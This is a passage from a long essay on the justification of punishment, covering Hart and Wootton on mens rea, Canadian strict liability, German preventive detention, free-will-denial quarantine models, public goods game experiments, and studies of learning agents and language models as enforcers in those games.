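Hart thought people gain in three ways. They can predict when the state will interfere with them, since someone who intends to obey the law can be fairly sure of staying out of prison. Their own choices help to determine whether they are punished. And those who are punished have at least had the satisfaction of doing what they wanted. Hart insisted that the criminal law first forbids the act, which distinguishes his view from Becker's similar-sounding view that a penalty is a price.

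Wootton's scheme would put these advantages at risk. Suppose a man slips on an icy pavement and knocks a stranger down. If assault no longer required a mental element, he would have committed assault. The police could charge him, a court could convict him, and experts could then investigate whether he needed treatment. He couldn't have prevented any of this by deciding never to hit anyone.

Wootton could reply that sensible police officers would ignore an obvious accident. No doubt they usually would, but the man would then depend on their good sense, whereas now he has a defence that they can't take away. A similar objection applies to keeping a prisoner locked up after his sentence ends because he is still dangerous, since he can't get out by deciding to obey the law.

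Hart also objected that some offences can't be described without mentioning what the person meant to do. A man who strikes a match beside a haystack may be attempting arson or lighting his pipe. Hart argued too that people don't regard one another merely as bodies whose movements are sometimes harmful. A light slap matters more to the person who receives it than a heavy accidental blow, because it was deliberate. He thought a legal system that treated the two alike until after conviction would neglect a distinction that ordinary social life depends on.

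He was more sympathetic to Wootton on mental illness. The review *The Morality of the Criminal Law, Two Lectures* quotes his description of a "moderate form of the new doctrine", under which prosecutors would still have to prove mens rea, but a defendant could not use a mental abnormality to escape conviction. The court would consider the abnormality when deciding what to do with him after conviction.

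Hart held that people should face the law's penalties only if they had the capacity and a fair opportunity to obey it. Negligent people can meet this condition. A signalman who falls asleep may not have chosen to cause a crash, but he could have stayed awake. Hart also recognised that the legal excuses may be little help to people whose extreme poverty made their crimes very hard to avoid.

### Whether Hart needs the idea of wrongdoing

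Hart's argument applies even when the forbidden act is harmless. Suppose a government bans radios that can receive foreign stations. A man buys a banned radio because the shopkeeper assures him that it can't receive them. The ban is unjust, and nobody who breaks it does anything morally wrong. It would still be worse to imprison this man than someone who knew what his radio could do, because this man tried to obey the law and had no fair chance of doing so. Hart made this kind of argument against the American scholar Jerome Hall, who based excuses on the idea that criminal liability requires moral guilt.

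Hart needs a moral view about what the state may fairly do to people, but that view concerns the punisher's conduct. His remark about the slap comes closer to wrongdoing, since people mind a deliberate slap largely because it shows contempt. His argument from choice and prediction would still hold without that remark.

A welfare-only agent can accept much of this argument, because people live better when they can make plans and worry less when an honest mistake won't send them to prison. Bentham had already defended excuses on utilitarian grounds, arguing that it is useless to punish people who acted by accident or while insane, because the threat of punishment could not have influenced them.

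Hart replied that Bentham had shown only that the threat doesn't work on those particular people. Punishing them might still deter others, who would otherwise hope to escape by faking an excuse, and Bentham's argument leaves out this effect. For example, allowing a defence of honest mistake might spare 20 people a year from punishment but lead to 60 more offences, because others would take chances and invent mistakes.

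A welfare-only agent would compare the suffering of the 20 with the harm from the 60 offences. It would also count the anxiety everyone would feel under a law without the defence, which might justify keeping it. But if a publicity campaign could remove the anxiety, the agent might abolish the defence and pay for the campaign. Hart thought a state might sometimes have to punish people without fault, but that it would sacrifice a principle by doing so. The agent would see no sacrifice beyond the 20 people's suffering, which it had already counted. It could enact every rule in Hart's system, but would keep each one only as long as it increased welfare overall.

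A coordination-rule agent would have even less use for the system. It would accept an excuse only if the rules included one, and would otherwise penalise the man with the radio.

### A polluted creek in Ontario

Lawyers disagree about mens rea most often over minor regulatory offences. Wootton saw the spread of strict liability, which allows a conviction without proof of fault, as a sign that the law was already moving toward her proposal. Hart found strict liability objectionable. In *R v Sault Ste Marie* (1978), the Supreme Court of Canada looked for a position between the two views.

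The city of Sault Ste Marie hired a company to dispose of its rubbish. The company piled it over some springs and close to a creek, which became polluted. Ontario prosecuted both the city and the company under a law against discharging harmful material into water, or causing or permitting others to do so. The courts had to decide whether the city could be guilty if it had neither known about the pollution nor been careless.

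Justice Brian Dickson, writing for a unanimous court, distinguished three kinds of offence:

- For true crimes, the prosecution must prove a guilty state of mind.
- For strict liability offences, it need only prove the act, but defendants escape conviction if they show that they took all reasonable care.
- For absolute liability offences, even the most careful defendant is guilty.

Many writers outside Canada use "strict liability" for what Dickson called absolute liability. Scanlon's careful milk seller, for example, falls under absolute liability in Dickson's terms. Dickson held that laws protecting public welfare, including the one at issue, normally create offences of the middle kind. They create absolute liability only if the legislature has made that clear.

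Wootton would presumably have convicted the city first and considered its precautions when setting the fine, because the creek was polluted whether or not the city had been careful. Supporters of absolute liability also argued that it makes people more careful and saves courts from long inquiries into fault. Dickson answered that there was no evidence of extra care. Someone who is already taking every reasonable precaution has little reason to do more if it won't help him in court. Absolute liability wouldn't save much time either, because judges hear about a defendant's precautions at sentencing anyway. This point about time also applies to Wootton's plan to move the question of precautions to sentencing, at least where the evidence is no harder to assess before conviction than after it.

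Hart's principle supports the defence of reasonable care more directly. A dairyman can avoid the risk of an undeserved conviction by selling his cows, but a city can't stop collecting rubbish. Under absolute liability, the city couldn't be sure of staying within the law. With the defence, it can protect itself by choosing its contractor carefully and checking the work.

A welfare-only agent would agree with Dickson if he was right about the facts, but it might not be convinced that he was. Absolute liability could lead firms to take precautions that a judge would never think to ask about, or drive the riskiest firms out of business, and the benefit of cleaner water might outweigh the harm of a few undeserved fines. Dickson also thought it objectionable in itself to convict someone who was not at fault, and he pointed out that even a minor conviction takes up the defendant's time and money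 and harms their reputation.

Under the middle category, a court can still convict some blameless defendants, because they have to prove that they were careful and will lose if the evidence is evenly balanced. Dickson thought this was fair because defendants usually know better than the prosecution what precautions they took. The city of Sault Ste Marie had not yet tried to prove that it took any, so the Supreme Court ordered a new trial.

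## German preventive detention: confinement for danger rather than guilt

Wootton's aim of preventing crime set no limit on how long a court could hold an offender it thought dangerous. German criminal law deals with this by treating guilt and danger separately. A court sends an offender to prison for what he did, and in some cases also orders that he stay locked up afterwards because of what he might do.

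### The two tracks

The first track consists of penalties, mainly prison sentences and fines. Judges set them according to the offender's guilt and may not go beyond it, even to protect the public. The second track consists of "measures of correction and prevention", which courts base on the danger the offender poses. Courts can send him to a psychiatric hospital or a clinic for addicts. If he was fully responsible for his crime but is likely to commit further serious crimes, they can order preventive detention (*Sicherungsverwahrung*), which begins when his prison sentence ends.

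German law justifies punishment and preventive detention differently. The Federal Constitutional Court, in *Headnotes to the judgment of the Second Senate of 4 May 2011* (2011), explained that the state may imprison people as punishment only for culpably committing a wrong, and that their culpability also limits the sentence. Preventive detention is legitimate only while the public's interest in safety outweighs the detainee's right to liberty, and his past offence matters only because it revealed that he was dangerous. The court called this detention a "special sacrifice" that the detainee makes for the general public, since it is based on a prediction that may be wrong.

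German lawyers had discussed such a system since the late nineteenth century. The Nazi government enacted it in November 1933, and later parliaments kept it. When a detainee took Germany to the European Court of Human Rights, in *Case of M. v. Germany* (2009), the government argued that the second track keeps prison sentences short, because judges don't have to lengthen them to protect the public. In 2006 Germany had 95 prisoners per 100,000 inhabitants, against 148 in England and Wales. This is weak evidence for the government's argument, since France had only 85 and had not yet introduced preventive detention. But France had about three times as many prisoners serving ten years or more, so the government may have been right about the longest sentences.

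### How ten years became an unlimited term

The man in that case, known as M., had spent only a few weeks outside prison since he was old enough to be prosecuted. In 1985, while living in a psychiatric hospital, he robbed and tried to murder a woman who had volunteered to take him out for the day. A court decided that his mental disorder no longer reduced his responsibility. It sentenced him to five years in prison and ordered preventive detention, which the law then limited to ten years for a first period. In 1998, when M. had served more than six of the ten years, parliament abolished the limit, including for people already in detention. German courts refused to release him in 2001.

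Both the German constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights forbid retroactive punishment. In 2004 Germany's Constitutional Court decided that the constitutional ban did not protect M., reasoning that a penalty expresses censure of culpable conduct, whereas his detention was only preventive. Feinberg would have defined punishment in much the same way. But M. lost a protection because of how the court classified his detention, which resembles the definitional stop that Hart complained about.

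The judges of the European court in Strasbourg decided for themselves whether M.'s detention was a penalty. They started from the fact that it followed a criminal conviction, then considered its purpose, procedure and severity. M. was held in a separate part of an ordinary prison. He could wear his own clothes and furnish his cell, but otherwise lived much like a convict serving a sentence. The judges found no special programme for making detainees less dangerous. They also thought that an unlimited term was partly a deterrent, and noted that M. had spent more than three times as long in preventive detention as his original sentence. They concluded that his detention was a penalty and that Germany had increased it retroactively, and awarded him €50,000.

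The Strasbourg judges reasoned that prevention can be part of punishment, so a preventive aim doesn't show that a measure is something else. They therefore did not need to decide that Germany was detaining M. for his guilt. The ban on retroactive penalties lets people know what they risk by breaking the law, and the judges seriously doubted that M. could have foreseen in 1985 that his term would be unlimited. His complaint is therefore close to a demand for a fair opportunity to avoid the extra years, and it doesn't depend on how wicked his crime was.

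A welfare-only agent would give the complaint less weight. It would value predictable laws because they help people plan and might deter crime. But M. had committed his crime long before, so the agent would mostly compare the harm of holding him longer with the harm he might do if released.

### Making detention different from prison

In 2011 the Constitutional Court kept its own definition of punishment but declared the main rules on preventive detention unconstitutional. It held that the detention must differ clearly from prison, a rule it called the "distance requirement". Since only the danger these people pose justifies holding them, they should lose no more than their outward liberty, and the state must help them become safe enough to leave.

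The court set minimum standards. Prisons must begin therapy during the original sentence, so that preventive detention might not be needed afterwards. If standard therapy doesn't work for a detainee, staff must design one for him, even if it costs more. He must live separately from prisoners and have a legal adviser, and he must be allowed trial periods outside unless there is a compelling reason to refuse them. A court must review his case at least once a year.

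German practice was far from this. About 30% of detainees received therapy, although 79.3% seemed to need it. Prisons rarely let detainees out unescorted, which made it hard for them to show they could behave safely. The court gave parliament until the end of May 2013 to replace the law. In the meantime, courts could keep holding people in M.'s position only if those people had a mental disorder and specific circumstances showed a high risk of the gravest violent or sexual offences.

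The new law took effect in June 2013. According to Hanke (2025), detention should normally end after ten years unless the detainee is still likely to commit serious offences. Prisons must also offer each detainee intensive, individual treatment and document the offer even if he refuses it. If a prison doesn't improve an inadequate offer, a court may have to release a high-risk offender.

A welfare-only agent would find that last rule strange, because a prison's failure to provide therapy doesn't make the man any less dangerous. It would prefer to keep him and improve the therapy. It might still accept the rule as a threat that gets prisons to pay for therapists, but it would want to break the rule whenever a really dangerous man was about to benefit from it. On the Constitutional Court's reasoning, however, the treatment is part of what entitles the state to hold him.

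The changes affected how the European Court of Human Rights classified the detention. *Ilnseher v. Germany* (2018) concerned a man convicted as a young offender, whom German courts had placed in preventive detention after his sentence. The majority held that his detention was no longer a penalty once he was in a new centre that treated his mental disorder. One dissenting judge thought the majority had misunderstood the purposes of preventive detention and underestimated its practical deficiencies. On the majority's view, whether detention is a penalty can depend on where the detainee is held and what treatment he receives, as well as on why a court detained him.

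Detainees from before the 1998 change were still bringing cases in the 2020s. The Constitutional Court's 2023 decision *Fortdauer der Unterbringung in der Sicherungsverwahrung über zehn Jahre in einem „Altfall“* dealt with how precisely judges must describe the offences they expect a detainee to commit, and how probable those offences must be. A February 2025 decision with the same title concerned the judges' duty to assess for themselves, with an expert's report, whether a detainee's unusual personality amounts to a mental disorder.

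In *Fortdauer der Unterbringung in der Sicherungsverwahrung* (May 2025), the court held that a lower court had violated a man's rights by refusing to rule on his detention once he had been deported. One issue was his interest in clearing his name. The detention evidently still carries a stigma, since someone leaving quarantine for an infection would not usually need to clear his name.

Few people are in preventive detention. Germany held 415 on 31 March 2007. The Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg counted 65 in March 2024 in its state, which has about 11 million people.

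### How often a prediction of danger is wrong

A false positive is a person whom a court judges dangerous but who would not have committed the predicted offence. Courts can't easily learn how many false positives they detain, because a person can't prove while locked up that he would have lived peacefully if free. The number depends on the accuracy of the test and on the base rate, which is the share of people in the group being assessed who would offend.

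As a hypothetical example, suppose a state tests 1,000 prisoners due for release. The test identifies 80% of those who would commit a serious violent offence within a year and clears 80% of those who would not.

| Base rate | Correctly judged dangerous | False positives | Share of those judged dangerous who would offend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 20% | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% |

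At a base rate of 5%, only 50 of the prisoners would offend, and the test finds 40 of them. But it also wrongly picks out 20% of the other 950, which is 190 people. In general, if the base rate is b, the test finds a share s of future offenders and it clears a share c of everyone else, then the share of people judged dangerous who would really offend is:

bs / (bs + (1 − b)(1 − c))

Even if the test were improved to classify 95% of dangerous people and 95% of harmless people correctly, half of the people it judged dangerous would still be harmless at a base rate of 5%.

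German law reduces this problem by limiting who can be detained. Under the main rule that applied to M., a court could order preventive detention only for someone who had just been sentenced to at least two years in prison for an intentional offence and had two earlier sentences of at least a year each. The offender must also have previously spent at least two years in custody. The base rate is presumably much higher among such people than among first offenders.

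False positives don't by themselves give a welfare-only agent a reason to release anyone. In the first row of the table, detaining all 230 people for a year would prevent 40 grave offences, or one for every 5.75 years of detention. If the offences were murders, each victim would lose far more than 5.75 years of life. The agent would therefore keep all 230 detained, provided that no milder measure, such as close supervision, worked nearly as well. It would regret the year lost by each of the 190 people who wouldn't have offended, but it wouldn't think that any of them had a claim to be released.

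### Offenders as carriers of disease

The American philosophers Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso defend a similar kind of confinement without the first track. They deny that anyone has the free will needed to deserve punishment. Many philosophers who share this view argue that if the past and the laws of nature determine everything, a person can only do what he actually does. They add that chance events in his brain wouldn't give him free will, because he wouldn't control them either.

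Vilhauer (2024), in *Free Will Denial, Punishment, and Original Position Deliberation*, starts from the weaker claim that we don't know whether people have free will, and that it is unjust to make them suffer for their guilt without knowing. This is harder to refute, since a defender of retribution has to show that people are free, not just that they might be.

Pereboom and Caruso's argument runs roughly as follows:

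1. Nobody deserves to suffer for what they have done.
2. People may still quarantine the carrier of a dangerous disease, who isn't to blame for it, because they have a right to defend themselves.
3. A violent person threatens others in a similar way, so they may confine him for the same reason.
4. They must do him no more harm than their protection requires.
5. They owe him decent conditions and help in becoming safe, just as they owe medical care to someone in quarantine.

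The first premise is about free will. A welfare-only agent can agree that nobody deserves to suffer, since it never uses the concept of desert. The second premise is about a right, but the agent could support quarantine because it prevents more harm than it causes. The third combines the same right with a prediction about harm. The agent would accept the fourth because unnecessary harm makes someone worse off without benefiting anyone. It would provide the care in the fifth premise when that did enough good, but it wouldn't think it owed the care to the detainee.

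None of the five premises requires the detainee to have done wrong; a person can carry typhoid without breaking any rule. Not requiring wrongdoing is an advantage if free will is an illusion, but it also means the model could allow the state to confine someone who has not yet done anything.

Supporters can reply that violence is much harder to predict from someone with no record, and that the state could usually supervise him instead. Both replies depend on the facts. If a scan could identify future killers almost perfectly, the right of self-defence would seem to permit detaining them before they had killed anyone. Some people will accept this, as they would accept quarantining a healthy man with a deadly infection. Others will think that the people it identified should first have a chance to obey the law. That demand is reasonable, but it adds a right to a fair opportunity that the quarantine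 argument doesn't supply. The European Convention gives such people some protection, because it allows purely preventive detention only to prevent a concrete and specific offence.

Indefinite terms are another difficulty. Most infections pass within weeks and doctors can test for them, whereas a violent disposition may last for decades and no test can show that it has gone. Quarantine can sometimes be long too, though. New York kept Mary Mallon, a cook who carried typhoid without being ill, in quarantine for more than twenty years. Supporters can also point to the fourth premise, which requires release as soon as confinement is no longer necessary. But M.'s history shows that this requirement may do little for someone whose keepers neither treat him nor let him demonstrate that he is safe.

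### Whether comfortable confinement would still deter

Suppose a woman murders her only rich uncle for his money. She has no other motive for violence and will probably never kill again. The quarantine model gives the state little reason to confine her, but releasing her may encourage other people to kill rich relatives for money.

Pereboom and Caruso answered the worry about deterrence with what they call "free general deterrence". Almost nobody wants to be confined, so confining dangerous people will discourage others as a side effect. The state doesn't have to justify using detainees to frighten anyone, because it confines them only for protection. This doesn't justify imprisoning the niece, because the state has no protective reason to confine her. Vilhauer reports that Pereboom now adds a consequentialist argument for deterrence, with limits on severity, that could justify imprisoning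 her. Caruso still accepts only free general deterrence.

The philosopher Saul Smilansky argues that confinement might not deter at all if the state treated detainees fairly. If they don't deserve to lose their liberty, the state must compensate them for the loss, and because the loss is enormous, the compensation must be too. Full compensation would leave a detainee no worse off than if he were free, so the threat of confinement would frighten nobody, and people with unhappy lives might commit crimes to be confined.

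Some philosophers reply that Norway's prisons are pleasant without attracting criminals. Vilhauer thinks this misses the point, because even Norwegian prisoners lose a great deal and are far from fully compensated. He suggests that the state might also owe released prisoners a trust fund, since years of confinement may have left them unable to hold a job. If we take their loss seriously, it isn't obvious why the fund should pay for only a modest life.

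Vilhauer makes the same point about real quarantine. If the government pays people well to stay in quarantine, young and healthy people may infect themselves on purpose to get the money. Officials must therefore keep the payments low enough to discourage this, so they are using the conditions of quarantine to deter people deliberately rather than as a side effect. He also imagines a prison warden who believes it is wrong to use prisoners to deter others. When she learns that her prison deters people, she has a reason to make it more comfortable until it no longer does.

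This argument works only if the warden still owes her prisoners something. If she has already given them everything they can claim, she can leave the prison as it is, and the deterrence is a side effect. Pereboom and Caruso therefore need to show that what the state owes detainees has a limit, and that confinement is still unpleasant once detainees have received all of it. The German detainees' extra pocket money and better cells don't seem to have made detention attractive, since M. spent years trying to get out, but those privileges were very small compared with what he had lost.

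A welfare-only agent doesn't face Smilansky's problem, because it doesn't believe it owes anyone compensation. It would make prison as comfortable as it could without encouraging too much crime. The problem arises only for people who reject desert but still think prisoners have rights.

### A contract made by the convicted

Vilhauer belongs to that group and tries to solve the problem with a social contract. He thinks people deserve certain treatment because they are persons, whatever they have done and whether or not they have free will. To work out what this implies for prison, he adapts a thought experiment by Rawls in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing their position in it. In Vilhauer's version, they assume a court will convict them of a crime.

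They would keep punishment, because they know that unchecked violence could eventually destroy social order and leave everyone at war with everyone else. They would accept prison for violent crimes, as long as life in prison was better than life in such a war. They would reject execution, since death isn't better than such a war, and would accept fines in proportion to wealth for non-violent crimes. They would also demand that prisoners have education, good health care, family visits and regular parole reviews. They would allow prison to be made less pleasant only if research showed that this kept it from becoming an incentive to crime, and only as much as that required.

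This gives Vilhauer a reason to limit the compensation. The state can tell a prisoner who asks for a luxurious trust fund that he would have agreed to do without it for his own sake, because such funds might help bring about the collapse he fears. The state uses him to deter others, but in a way that he would rationally accept. Vilhauer adds that such prisons would be fully justified only in a society that distributed wealth fairly and spent heavily on jobs, education and voluntary therapy for people at risk of offending.

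The contract also protects people whom the police wrongly suspect. When the same people assume only that someone has accused them, they choose the highest standard of proof that still keeps order. Vilhauer thinks this is proof beyond reasonable doubt, interpreted as close to certainty. Under that standard, nobody could impose a prison sentence based on a 17% chance.

Victims have less reason to like this contract. Those who draw it up consider only the interests of people whom the state punishes or accuses, because Vilhauer thinks that deliberately harming people requires a stronger justification than failing to protect them. He admits that the result may not be fair to everyone else. A city could have twice as many assaults as it has now without falling into a war of all against all, and it isn't clear that the contract would allow harsher prisons to reduce the number of assaults. An agent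 that cares only about welfare would take the extra victims into account, and its policy seems more reasonable in this respect.

Denying free will may also threaten the idea of wrongdoing. Many philosophers hold that a person ought to do something only if he can. If a burglar could not have stayed at home, it seems false that he ought to have, and so he did nothing wrong. By the same reasoning, an official who tortured a detainee would have done nothing wrong, and the detainee's rights would be worth very little.

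Vilhauer replies that we could either give up the principle that "ought" implies "can" or understand "can" in terms of what people know when they deliberate. On the second reading, the official can treat the detainee decently if, for all he knows, he might do so. This works well for decisions people have yet to make, which is when they need moral advice. It is less clear that this reading lets us say the burglar acted wrongly last night, now that we know what he did. But a contract about how to treat him concerns what officials should do next, so it can still hold even if we cannot say he acted wrongly.

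## Public goods games: sanctions that enforce a rule, good or bad

Courts and prison officials sanction people, but people also sanction one another. Economists study these peer sanctions with the public goods game. In the standard version, four players each receive 20 tokens, worth real money, and privately decide how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, including those who put in nothing. A contributed token therefore creates 1.6 tokens for the group but returns only 0.4 to the contributor.

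| What the players do | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns |
|---|---|---|
| All four contribute everything | 32 | – |
| Three contribute everything and one nothing | 24 | 44 |
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 |

Whatever the others do, a player earns most by keeping her tokens, yet all four do better if everyone contributes than if nobody does.

Some versions add a second stage, in which players see what everyone contributed and can spend their own tokens to reduce other players' earnings. Each token spent removes three. Suppose the three contributors each spend 3 tokens on the free rider. His earnings fall from 44 to 17, which is less than the 32 he would have earned by contributing. But if one contributor leaves the sanctioning to the other two, she ends the round with 24 tokens instead of 21, and the free rider still falls to 26, which is also below 32. Each contributor would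 therefore prefer that the others do the sanctioning.

### Paying to punish strangers

Sigmund (2007) describes the best-known version, which the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002. Groups played six rounds without punishment and six with it. Contributions fell when players couldn't punish and rose quickly when they could, to nearly the whole endowment by Sigmund's account. This happened even when the experimenters formed new groups after every round and told the players they would never meet the same person twice.

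A player in those groups could not gain by reforming a free rider, since only strangers would benefit from the free rider's later contributions. Elster (2005) explains that this is why Fehr called punishing free riders "altruistic punishment". In several such experiments, even the experimenter couldn't tell who made which choice, so players weren't punishing to impress anyone.

A selfish player would not pay to punish under these conditions, but a welfare-only agent might. In the example above, the contributors spend 9 tokens to destroy 27, a total loss of 36. A free rider who starts contributing all 20 of his tokens adds 12 to the group's earnings each round, because each token creates a net gain of 0.6. Three rounds of full contributions would make up the loss, and a welfare-only agent counts that gain even though it goes to strangers. It would never punish anyone in the last round of the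 last game, because no later contributions could make up the loss.

A coordination-rule agent would punish then too if the group had a rule that everyone contributes, just as the warden sends a passenger back down an empty staircase at midnight. Neither agent needs to believe that the free rider has wronged the others.

### Punishing people who give too much

Fehr and Gächter's result suggests that sanctions support cooperation. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) found that whether they do depends on where the players live. They ran the same game with 1,120 university students in 16 cities, using fixed groups of four and ten rounds in each condition.

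Students in every city punished free riders. In some cities they also punished, just as harshly, people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment. It was rarest in Boston and Melbourne and most common in Muscat and Athens. Weak norms of civic cooperation and weak rule of law in a country both predicted it.

Cities with more antisocial punishment tended to cooperate less. When players could punish, average contributions ranged from 29% to 90% of the endowment across cities. Where high contributors also risked punishment, punishing low contributors did less to raise their contributions. One likely reason is that free riders have little incentive to contribute if contributors get punished too.

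Revenge explains some of this. Across the cities as a whole, players who had lost more tokens in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next. They didn't know who had punished them, but they could guess it was someone who had contributed more.

Revenge may not be the only motive for punishing generous people, because people sometimes object to generosity itself. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* describes bargaining and third-party punishment games with 1,762 adults from 15 populations, several of which were willing to punish "excessive generosity". Such a group may have a rule against giving more than others do. Its members enforce the rule by the same method that Boston students used against free riders, and become poorer as a result.

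### Hats and drains

*Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson 1992) presents a general version of this result. People who punish free riders provide a public good at some loss to themselves, so those who cooperate but don't punish do better than the punishers (Henrich and Boyd 2001). Boyd and Richerson showed that a group can prevent this if its members also punish anyone who fails to punish. But the same arrangement can sustain any behaviour that involves a loss to the individual, whether or not it benefits the group.

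For example, suppose ten villagers have a rule that everyone must wear a heavy hat, which is as unpleasant as losing 2 tokens a day. If someone goes bareheaded, each of the other nine spends 1 token to take 3 from him, so he loses 27 tokens to save 2. If one of the nine refuses to join in, the other eight punish her the same way, and she loses 24 tokens to save 1. Nobody can gain by taking off the hat or by refusing to enforce the rule. The village loses the equivalent of 20 tokens a day, and because everyone obeys, people rarely see a punishment that might lead them to question the rule's purpose.

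If the rule instead requires each villager to spend the same effort clearing a drain that would otherwise flood the houses, the penalties and incentives stay the same, but the village is much better off with the rule. A visitor who recorded only who punished whom could not tell the drain village from the hat village.

A coordination-rule agent, which wants only useful rules, should enforce the drain rule and drop the hat rule. But it could easily mistake the hat rule for a useful one, because in both villages each person has a good reason to conform, since the others will punish him if he doesn't. To see that the hats are useless, the agent has to ask how the village would fare if nobody wore them and nobody objected.

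### A taboo on a harmless berry

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, studied enforcers with even less information about their rules. Their agents were small neural networks that learned by trial and error to collect as many points as possible. Eight at a time moved around a two-dimensional world eating berries worth 4 points each. One kind was poisonous and reduced the value of later berries to 1 point, but only after 100 time steps. This delay made it very hard for an agent to learn what had harmed it.

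Agents could also zap one another, which normally took 20 points from the attacker and 35 from the target. The experimenters compared three sets of rules:

- With no taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison.
- With a taboo on the poisonous berry, any agent that ate one changed colour in the eyes of the others, and whoever zapped it earned 15 points. The agents learned to zap offenders and then to leave the poisonous berries alone.
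- With an additional taboo on a harmless berry, the agents spent less time poisoned than they did with the useful taboo alone.

An earlier version of the paper, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), calls the ban on the harmless berry a silly rule. The ban helped because it produced more offenders, which gave the agents more practice at catching them. Agents can use the same skill to enforce any taboo, and once enforcement was quick and reliable, they learned more easily what to avoid. But the ban raised the group's total score only modestly, and only in the middle of training. Later, the burden of enforcing a pointless rule presumably offset this benefit.

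These agents had no concept of a rule, let alone of wrongdoing, but they still became competent enforcers. Each pursued its own points, so they were not really coordination-rule agents. The experimenters made enforcement easier by rewarding it and by marking offenders without error, whereas a real enforcer may have to act on a false report. The experimenters also chose the taboos, so the experiment doesn't explain where rules come from.

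The two taboos were identical to an enforcer, because an offender looked the same and was worth the same 15 points whichever berry it had eaten. The useful taboo was valuable because the agents couldn't discover the poison for themselves, so an agent that enforced only the rules whose purpose it could see would have dropped that taboo too.

The silly rule is also awkward for a welfare-only agent, which would have a reason to keep it as long as the benefit of the practice outweighed the harm. An agent that ate a harmless berry lost 35 points so that others could improve their aim. A person punished this way could say that he had hurt nobody and that the town had banned a perfectly good berry. He would have done nothing wrong except break the rule. On Scanlon's theory, the town must count the lost option of eating the berry when it justifies the rule, as it must with whistling.

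People often learn whom to punish by watching others, as the title of *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) indicates. This works well in a town that punishes free riders, but a newcomer to a town that punishes generosity will learn to punish generous people. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* raises a similar worry about machines, because people often follow norms that they don't endorse or that go against their own interests, and a robot that copied those norms would copy the mistakes too.

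### Whether people punish breaches or wrongs

Feinberg thought that punishment expresses resentment, and a defender of his view could object that the account so far leaves out the resentment punishers are expressing. A student in Boston who gives up 3 tokens to hurt a free rider is angry because he took advantage of her. Herrmann and colleagues offer much the same explanation, that people punish free riders because they feel exploited and think someone has violated a norm of fairness.

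One way to test this is to change whether most people cooperate. If people punish mainly to make others conform, they should punish whatever is unusual, including cooperation where most people are selfish. In *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2024), 544 adults played a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or to defect, meaning to exploit the other's cooperation. Participants met a different computer-controlled partner in every round and could spend up to 3 points to remove up to 30 of the partner's. For some participants, 60% of partners cooperated, and for the rest, 60% defected. All participants knew which was more common.

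Cooperators punished defectors more when most partners cooperated, as the conformity theory predicts. But defectors seldom punished cooperators when most partners defected, and did so more often when cooperation was common, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

Some earlier evidence for conformity may also have a simpler explanation. *Defectors, not norm violators, are punished by third-parties* (2014) points out that punishing defectors costs less when there are few of them, so people may punish rare defectors more without caring that defection is unusual.

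These results count against an agent that takes its rules from what most people do, but not against a coordination-rule agent that enforces cooperation because cooperation is useful. That rule stays useful when most people break it, so such an agent would punish only the defectors in each group.

A more direct test is to change the names of the two choices while keeping the payoffs the same. Philippsen and colleagues report that cooperators punish defectors more when the names invite a moral interpretation than when the names are neutral, so the players are apparently responding to what the act means. A supporter of the coordination view can reply that players also learn from the moral names which choice the rule forbids. With neutral names, players may not realize there is a rule.

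The same doubt applies to *Punish and Voice* (2013), which compared punishment, messages about the norm, and the two together. As its full title indicates, punishment increased cooperation when it came with a message about the norm. Feinberg would expect this, and the fine in Haifa came without such a message. But a message can both express disapproval and provide information. To separate the two effects, experimenters would have to tell every player the rule in advance and vary only whether the punisher condemns the breach.

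Anger is also weaker evidence of a moral judgment than it seems. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023) suggests that much enforcement happens simply because unfamiliar behaviour makes people uncomfortable, and therefore less friendly to whoever caused it. This would explain why someone scowls at a stranger's table manners, but it fits poorly with the participants who left unusual cooperators alone.

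Even if human punishers resent wrongs, resentment doesn't guarantee that they enforce good rules. The free riders who retaliated against high contributors were probably angry too, and may have felt unfairly treated. To show that they were mistaken, we need a view about who wronged whom, which the strength of their anger can't provide.

### Language models in the same game

Researchers have begun to test large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in these games. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, used Herrmann and colleagues' version, with four players, ten rounds and the same payoffs. Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). For comparison, Teo puts the average human contribution in the final round at 3.0 tokens without punishment and 15.2 with it.

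| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 |

The comparison with people is slightly unfair, because the models were already contributing far more than 3 tokens without punishment. The 7-billion-parameter model could have added at most 4.44 tokens. But contributions fell at every model size, and a limit on how much they could rise can't explain why they fell.

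This may be partly because models at three sizes took more tokens from players who had contributed more. Unlike the human players, these models did not seem to be taking revenge, since losing tokens in one round had almost no relation to punishing in the next. The largest model did target low contributors, but its contributions still fell a little.

Teo also tested whether the sanction's name matters. Depending on the prompt, models could "punish" other members, "deduct" from them, "charge" them fees or assign points to them, with the same cost and effect each time. The table gives average contributions in the final round.

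| Model size (billions of parameters) | Deduction | Fee | Points | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10.79 | 9.78 | 9.34 | 11.08 |
| 7 | 13.59 | 16.03 | 13.07 | 12.57 |
| 14 | 10.29 | 7.73 | 5.92 | 10.70 |
| 32 | 7.50 | 5.49 | 5.87 | 7.98 |

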